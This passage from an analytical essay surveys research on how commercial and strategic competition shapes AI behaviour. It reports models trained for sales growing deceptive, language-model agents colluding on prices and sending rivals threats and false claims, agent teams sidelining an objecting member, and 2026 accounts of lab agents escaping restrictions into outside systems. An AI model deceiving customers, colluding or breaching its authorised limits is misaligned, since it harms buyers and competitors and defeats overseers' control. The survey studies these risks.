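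The abstract of "Moloch's Bargain" pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different kinds of training. The training that produced the 6.3-point gain raised deception by only 5.7%. With the simpler version of the training, Qwen won almost no extra customers, yet its misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024. Some of the deception may therefore come from the training itself, whether or not it increases sales.

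The experiment's main weakness is that its customers were simulated. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But those people never received the product, whereas a real buyer whose silicone case turns out to be plastic can return it and leave a bad review. The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of life story. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but on average election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Other simulations have the same problem. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, cites a benchmark on which the scores AI sales agents got from two simulated customers correlated at only 0.24.

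*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) adds support from a different set-up, in which AI buyers and sellers haggled over goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a private limit on the price it would accept, and sometimes one side knew both limits. Even without special training, the better-informed agents were misleading, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, yet they usually got the worse deal. Training the agents on profit made them better bargainers and less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they became so aggressive that their combined gains fell.

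Other training has had different effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a short run of trial-and-error training produced no clear change in behaviour, while training aimed at honesty made a model lie less often. Tannenbaum reports a trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 live websites, in which an AI sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% while returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within preset limits. He works for the company that makes the agent, so the result needs independent confirmation. But the company had trained the agent not to invent discounts or product features, and a filter checked prices before customers saw them, whereas El and Zou's models had only an instruction to be truthful.

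### High prices without an agreement

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high break the law in most countries. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring and corrects the estimate after every attempt. Two programs set prices repeatedly. Each could see the other's last price, but they could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

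Suppose a product costs £1 to make. Two competing firms would charge about £1.47, while a monopolist would charge about £1.92. At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 34p per potential customer. A firm that undercuts its rival by charging £1.67 earns 41p until the rival reacts. If the rival then drops to the competitive price for a single round and the first firm follows, both earn 22p, so the undercutter loses more than the 7p it gained.

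The programs learned this behavior. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. Two programs typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, while four captured 56%. But the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be far too slow for a real shop.

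The first field evidence on pricing software came from German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. The stations did not disclose whether they used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. According to their 2020 working paper, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had a local competitor. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the software had to learn. However, the researchers could not inspect the software, and rivals who bought it from the same supplier might have raised prices for reasons other than what the software learned.

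Language models don't need the long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of two firms in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, but the results depended heavily on small differences in wording. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit brought the firms close to monopoly profits, while instructions mentioning that lower prices sell more goods led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

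Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence that concern about price wars raises prices than the agent's own explanation would be. An updated version of the paper reports that the main result also holds for the much newer GPT-5.2. A manager could therefore accidentally cause high prices with an instruction that sounds like ordinary business advice.

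The best-known court case concerned a more familiar kind of coordination. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US government alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to align their prices. The settlement bars the software from using such data to set rents (Justice Department, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025) and stops the company from training its models on data from active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages (Fortune, 2025), but it accepted three years of outside monitoring (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). A judge approved the deal in May 2026.

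The parties settled, so the court never decided whether the software had raised rents. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The settlement also leaves open the problem that Calvano and colleagues identified. Their programs needed only a rival's public price, so a ban on sharing private data would not have stopped them.

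### AI agents in charge of a business

Running a business involves many more decisions than setting a price, and early AI agents were bad at it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents manage a simulated vending machine for months. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, announced that the business had closed, then sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees" when the simulation kept charging it. Newer agents still struggle with harder versions. In *AutoVend* (2026), where they supply a network of machines from a shared warehouse, four out of five did worse than a simple stock-control rule.

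Andon Labs, the company where Petersson works, also runs a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena. Usually four agents run rival machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day and is scored on its own profit. They can see one another's prices, trade goods and send emails. Their instructions tell them to run a profitable business but neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty.

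*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, which involved 13 advanced models. It classifies 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or a false claim. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $3.00 for water. False claims were the most common problem, and the researchers could check many of them against the simulation's records.

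An agent's odds of sending a rival a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if that rival had sent it one, and 1.58 times as high if the agent was low on stock. For the average email, either condition would raise the chance of misalignment from 12.6% to about 19%. These are correlations, but they suggest that dishonesty spreads from one agent to another and increases under pressure. More capable models behaved no worse than weaker ones. Li and colleagues also cite Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that price collusion weakened when the AI agents differed as much as they usually do in real markets. If that holds, collusion is a greater risk in an industry whose firms all rent the same model than in one whose firms use several.

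*MemeEconomy* (2026) tested ten models in a simulated economy under normal and desperate conditions. All ten scored higher on the study's measure of misalignment under desperate conditions, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 6.9 points for Mistral Small to 26.3 for Qwen3-235B.

A company may also replace a whole department with a team of AI agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that the agents in such a team can fail badly at checking one another's work. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting projects based on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. For example, a team might have to advise a bank on how to increase its profits, when a real bank had done so through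 discriminatory lending. The other two tasks called for software that would recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who rated a sample of the consulting proposals without knowing their origin gave the teams 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore the wider consequences. When an agent in a consulting team objected, others left it out of later emails and carried on. In one software project, an agent that had written a more balanced program approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. Wiener feared the same loss of responsibility in human organisations.

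The problem varied by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but stayed the same in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both in teams and alone. The researchers, several of whom work for Anthropic, chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict. The results show that a team can behave worse than its members, but not how often this happens in real companies.

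### Feeds trained for engagement

Social media companies have run a version of El and Zou's experiment on billions of people for more than a decade. Their recommendation systems learn which posts and videos people will click, watch or answer, and show them more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed about 800 users in early 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Readers found anger in 62% of the political posts the algorithm chose and 52% of the political posts in the other set. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. As with flattery, a system that learns from people's immediate reactions can give them things they would not choose on reflection.

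It has been much harder to show that recommendation algorithms change what people believe. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these people spent much less time on the apps and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility towards the other party changed measurably. Critics later pointed out that Meta, which owns both apps, had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ordinary algorithm may have shown less misinformation than usual. Experiments on YouTube with nearly 9,000 people also found little effect from short exposure to slanted recommendations.

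Other experiments found larger effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how much hostile political content about 1,250 people saw on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days in 2024. This shifted their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on some current issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. A company may therefore be unable to undo the effects of a harmful recommendation system by removing it.

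Courts ask whether a product harmed a particular person. In 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who harmed herself while suffering from depression. He said algorithms had given her some of the material without her asking for it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them compulsively since childhood. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its apps. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

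These findings are compatible with small average effects. If an algorithm seriously harms one teenager in a thousand and does nothing to the rest, an experiment on a few thousand people will probably miss the effect, but among 10 million teenage users, 10,000 would be harmed. The verdicts don't show how common the harm is, because each jury heard evidence about one person or one state. The Los Angeles case also covered features such as endless scrolling, which would keep people on an app even without a clever algorithm.

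### What happened once people noticed

This research gives good evidence that rewarding AI for commercial success can produce false advertising, high prices and angrier politics. These are ordinary harms that people caused before AI. The selection-pressure argument also requires that competition sustains a harm, or makes it worse, after people have seen it. The simulations could not test this, because nobody in them was trying to stop the harm. Where developers did try, as with honesty training or the checks on Tannenbaum's sales agent, they seem to have had some success. OpenAI also refused to let El and Zou train one of its models on election material, though there was no similar barrier for sales.

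Facebook's history is informative because its staff noticed problems and the company had to decide what to do. From 2017, its ranking system counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Internal documents that the *Washington Post* reported in 2021 show that employees soon worried about rewarding controversy, and that by 2019 the company's data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, three years after the system was introduced. Users then saw less misinformation and violent content, and were just as active as before.

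Facebook was less willing to make corrections that might reduce engagement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal memo from April 2020 about another change to the ranking system, one that had already reduced the spread of false political and health information. According to the memo, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if that would materially reduce the company's main measure of engagement. Facebook thus fixed part of the problem, but competition for attention limited how far the fix went.

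The worst case is Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. Local groups had by then been warning Facebook about hate speech for years. In March 2018 the head of a UN investigation said that social media had played a "determining role". Facebook later removed the army's commander from the site and admitted that it had not done enough. It is uncertain how much Facebook's algorithm contributed, because soldiers were also running fake pages to spread propaganda, and they would have attacked the Rohingya even without Facebook.

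Myanmar is the closest example here of a harm that grew after people had noticed it, but the people who noticed were not in a position to act. *Reuters* found that in early 2015 only two people who could read Burmese were reviewing posts for Facebook, although millions in Myanmar were already using it. The country brought in little revenue, so Facebook lost almost nothing by responding slowly, and the Rohingya had no way to make it respond faster.

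## Whether AI developers race or hold back

Facebook's managers could have done more to reduce harm on their site, but rivals were competing for the same users. The companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar choice before each release, because every extra month of testing gives competitors time to catch up. In 2026 two of these companies paused parts of their work anyway, so they are a good test of the selection-pressure argument.

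### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between racing and holding back mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability, c, is drawn at random from 0 to a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

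A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

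If two bitterly hostile companies (µ = 1, e = 1) both start at a safety level of 0.9, either can raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point by cutting its safety level by 0.01. A win is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. The cut also adds 0.01 to its chance of causing a disaster if it wins, but this extra risk only counts against it in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Both companies therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The race then ends in disaster half the time, and each company's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe.

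The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases, all with µ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals make the race more dangerous, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the risks of winning carelessly. Less hostility makes it safer. Surprisingly, information can add to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If every team knows every team's ability, the strongest always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one who is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2.

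The results also depend on how much a team can gain by taking risks. If ability mattered twice as much, with µ = 2, the two hostile companies in the worked example would both choose complete safety. When ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The model describes a single race for an enormous prize, whereas AI companies compete over a long series of releases, each of which may bring in customers for a few months. Companies have less reason to take risks for these smaller prizes, but more occasions to take them. The model also leaves out how safe the losers' AI systems are, even though a system doesn't have to be the best to cause an accident.

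In the model, precautions do not improve a team's performance. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers would need some safety to make their AI work in the real world. Another commenter wanted to add a government regulator to the model. In the worked example, if a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, both companies would choose exactly 0.9. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each company's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, so companies in such a race would have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

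### Promises with exceptions for rivals

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the dangers of its models. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use that same week, so a company that yields to competition on one promise can still resist pressure on another.

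OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. If every company kept to the last condition, none could be the first to lower its standards, though all could partly lower them in response to a careless outsider. OpenAI has since said it is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

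The race model helps explain why a company might want such exceptions. Suppose one of the two hostile companies commits to complete safety while the other stays at 0.5. The careful company's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in eight, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

But the other company now has a slower rival, so it can be more careful too. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, which would lower the chance of disaster to about 12%. The company that made the pledge would also do better than before, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25. An unconditional pledge can therefore benefit even a selfish company, as long as its rival believes the pledge and responds. A pledge that lapses when the competition gets close cannot have this effect, because the rival can make it lapse by speeding up. The benefit is much smaller when more companies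 are racing. With five, one company's pledge would lower the chance of disaster only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four would still be racing one another.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on a similar kind of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that his strategy works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by leading it.

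In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting tactic but thinks the overall trade-off is bad, because Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once and he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

### What the companies paused

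In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got past their restrictions and into other organisations' computer systems. The companies stopped some of their work in response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for the company's latest models intended for release. In August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

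On 1 September OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the most serious rating in the company's own framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed Astra for safety work, but it did not withhold the model because of the rating. It began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, with stronger safeguards.

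OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also barred internet access during this training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. OpenAI kept selling models during the pause, and it lists new ones on 22 and 29 September.

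The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, at most about seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. According to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the newer model was considerably better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it added filters for some cybersecurity requests.

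Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and its external cybersecurity tests for several weeks in the summer. In November it announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no particular security incident had prompted the delay.

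The company continued smaller-scale research and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It was also testing a rule to wait 14 days before using a new leading model in research to make future models more capable. The rule is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

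Employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* says the letter assumes that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to address the risk. Having that option demands less of companies than slowing down, which may be why they could endorse the letter while still competing.

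Amodei made more specific proposals in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

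### Whether the restraint cost anything

Google kept releasing models while the other two were slowing parts of their work. It launched Gemini 4 Argon, then three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). One of them, Carbon, beat Anthropic's newest model on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Anthropic's own results. Google says the last, Neon, came first on an independent index of coding agents. Google gained some ground, but it might have done so even if the others hadn't slowed down, and Anthropic's model was ahead on other tests. None of these results shows that customers switched suppliers because of a pause.

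The length of each pause matters too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Amodei argues that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, while OpenAI's 11 days is about an eighth. The September pause probably did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position, whatever its rivals did. It also overlapped with Anthropic's difficulties, though not with any known pause at Google.

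Companies unsurprisingly say that holding back puts them at a serious disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. It also complains that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. To help create a common measure, OpenAI has published its progress on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The race model only partly supports sharing this kind of information. In that model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, but companies already know a lot about their own models. If each team knows only its own ability, making everyone's public can lower the danger when hostility is moderate. For two teams in the table, it falls from 56%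 to 42%, but there is no such benefit when hostility is at its highest. More information about rivals' precautions would address OpenAI's complaint better.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary, questions whether Anthropic deserves much credit for its delay. It notes that outsiders never saw the original date, cannot see when pretraining starts and have no say in when the company is satisfied, and that the products Anthropic was selling that autumn arrived on time. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The prospectus presented safety measures as a financial risk because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

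Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion in that sale, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so it had good reason to look responsible. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei's essay made news, but Tech Trenches concedes that this proves little, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. An investor might also see six weeks of security work as a good way to protect a very expensive model from theft.

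Fear of lawsuits and lost customers probably explains much of what OpenAI did in the summer. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Those organisations can sue and complain to regulators. Few businesses would buy an agent that might attack their suppliers, so safety also helped OpenAI sell its product. Anthropic's November delay fits this explanation less well because no incident had prompted it, though investors would also have punished a theft.

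Lawsuits cannot make a company take full account of a disaster that would cause far more damage than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but think that liability is not enough by itself.

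Genuine concern about harm probably contributed too. People who believe their product could kill millions have reason to be careful even when nobody can sue them, and some of these steps used staff and computing power that could have gone into better products. But one can explain the companies' behaviour without assuming that concern usually outweighs competition. They delayed particular training runs and one flagship model for days or weeks, and kept selling other models. This is more restraint than the race model predicts for very hostile rivals, but much less than a company would need if making its models safe took years.

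### Rules from outside

Both companies now ask for rules that would bind everyone. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI called in September for international standards to solve collective action problems. Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments when a company starts training a leading model, when it starts using the model internally, and before release. Authorities could stop training if safeguards were inadequate. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

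Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's plan very dangerous. He objected that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the most advanced level, so a small firm would be exempt at first. It would have to comply if it caught up, though, and Anthropic could afford far more lawyers. A company's wish for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives, since a company trapped in a race and one seeking a monopoly might both ask for the same law.

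The European Union currently has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Competitors cannot gain by breaking a rule if the Commission enforces it against all of them. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when the agents escaped in 2026. A company could also delay its European release while it raced ahead elsewhere.

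New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. This would let rivals and regulators see more of what companies do. The maximum fine is $3 million, for repeated violations. Anthropic raised about 27,000 times that amount in its share sale, so the law will have to influence large developers mainly through publicity.

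The White House accord of 29 September has even less legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the agreement. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Unless the accord leads to real inspections, it gives each company little reason to believe the others. With inspections, it could still help, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that its rivals can check, and those rivals are more likely to respond by being careful themselves.

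An agreement with China would matter more than any of these measures to Americans who fear that slowing down would give China the lead. In September the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. Regular contact might reduce hostility, and in the race model less hostility means less danger. But Amodei, who hopes to cooperate with China on safety, also wants to keep it behind by denying it advanced chips.

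American rules might also slow China without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible while Chinese companies are catching up, but the rules would stop slowing them this way if they took the lead. An agreement would be harder to verify than the Montreal Protocol, which succeeded partly because governments could measure banned gases in the air. They have no equivalent way to measure how carefully a foreign company trains its AI.

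### Whether capitalism is to blame

All the companies in this race seek profit, but the pressure to race might not disappear under another economic system. State ownership did not make the Soviet Union careful, because it was still competing with the United States. It had no private arms companies, but it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. It also secretly developed biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention that banned them. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat.

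Capitalism probably makes AI develop faster. Someone who owns computing power expects to profit from better AI, and companies can raise money from investors who hope for the same. An official in a planned economy would gain much less personally from buying the same chips. Governments also have reasons to be more cautious than companies, since they must deal with unemployment, unrest and the damage from accidents. But they have reasons to hurry too, especially if they expect a war. China's government, for example, directs much of the country's investment in AI and cares who is ahead.

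The race model assumes only rivals, some hostility between them and an advantage from taking risks. It doesn't include profits or private property. Suppose two governments took over all the AI companies, replacing five moderately hostile firms (e = 0.5) with two bitterly hostile states (e = 1). If everyone knew everyone's ability, the chance of disaster would stay at about 67%. If nobody knew anyone's ability, including their own, it would fall from 60% to 50%. Public ownership would reduce the risk much more if the two governments also trusted each other.

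## How such harms could become a catastrophe before AGI

Most of the harms described so far, such as high petrol prices and false accusations of benefit fraud, left courts, governments and rival firms able to respond. A harm becomes catastrophic when it overwhelms that ability. This can happen because the damage is enormous, because so many institutions fail at once that none can help the others, or because failures come faster than people repair them. An existential catastrophe must also be permanent, which is a much harder condition to meet.

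### How present AI could add to older dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen begin with how AI changes the balance of power among states, corporations and citizens. They worry that the mere belief in an AI arms race does harm, because it discourages states from cooperating and makes safety seem like a luxury. Their example for states and corporations is Australia, which proposed in 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the two sides reached an agreement. AI surveillance also gives governments more power over citizens, and private companies supply much of the equipment.

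These changes can worsen older dangers. Tension between nuclear powers makes a first strike more likely and gives governments a reason to develop biological weapons. Social media algorithms that spread false information make it harder to organise a response to a pandemic or to climate change. Polarised parliaments pass fewer laws, including those meant to reduce existential risks. AI may also help someone design a pathogen, a risk that does not depend on a change in anyone's power.

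Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew these links as a diagram. In it, relations between states affect five of the six sources of danger, while surveillance of citizens leads only to a repressive regime that nobody can overthrow. They tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve particular attention. But counting arrows doesn't measure how strong each link is, and they give no numbers for the links.

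A hypothetical calculation shows why the strength matters. Suppose AI raises the chance of a great-power war this century from 20% to 25%, and one such war in fifty would end in human extinction. AI then adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is an expected eight million deaths with eight billion people alive. So someone can think an existential catastrophe by this route is very unlikely and still want governments to spend a lot on preventing it.

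### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that Nick Bostrom had described a slow route in 2002, in which evolution erodes human values.

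Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose each disruption reduces a society's capacity to cope by 10 points, and each year of repairs restores 4. If disruptions come every three years, the society recovers fully each time. If they come every two years, it loses a net 2 points each time and falls from 100 to 50 in 50 years, even though no single disruption is worse than before. Competition could contribute by making disruptions more frequent or by leading firms and governments to spend less on repairs.

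Kasirzadeh sets her main scenario in 2040. Fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and the false stories they already believe make it harder to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems of hospitals and telephone networks become serious. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

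She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That connectedness explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. The same connections carried vaccines and emergency loans, and the world economy was growing again by 2021.

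The second objection is that nobody can predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across many banks. Monitoring is sensible, but it doesn't make the hypothesis easy to test. Until someone specifies the point at which a society can no longer recover, the hypothesis is consistent with almost any run of bad news and also with a good decade.

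Competition helps explain the rival blocs in her story and the companies that resist paying for the unemployed, but the final blow is a deliberate attack. Her AI systems of 2040 also maintain and improve themselves, so they may be close to AGI or past it. War and shared computer systems are better tests of the argument with today's technology, because some of the links in the chain of events already exist there.

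### Military decisions under time pressure

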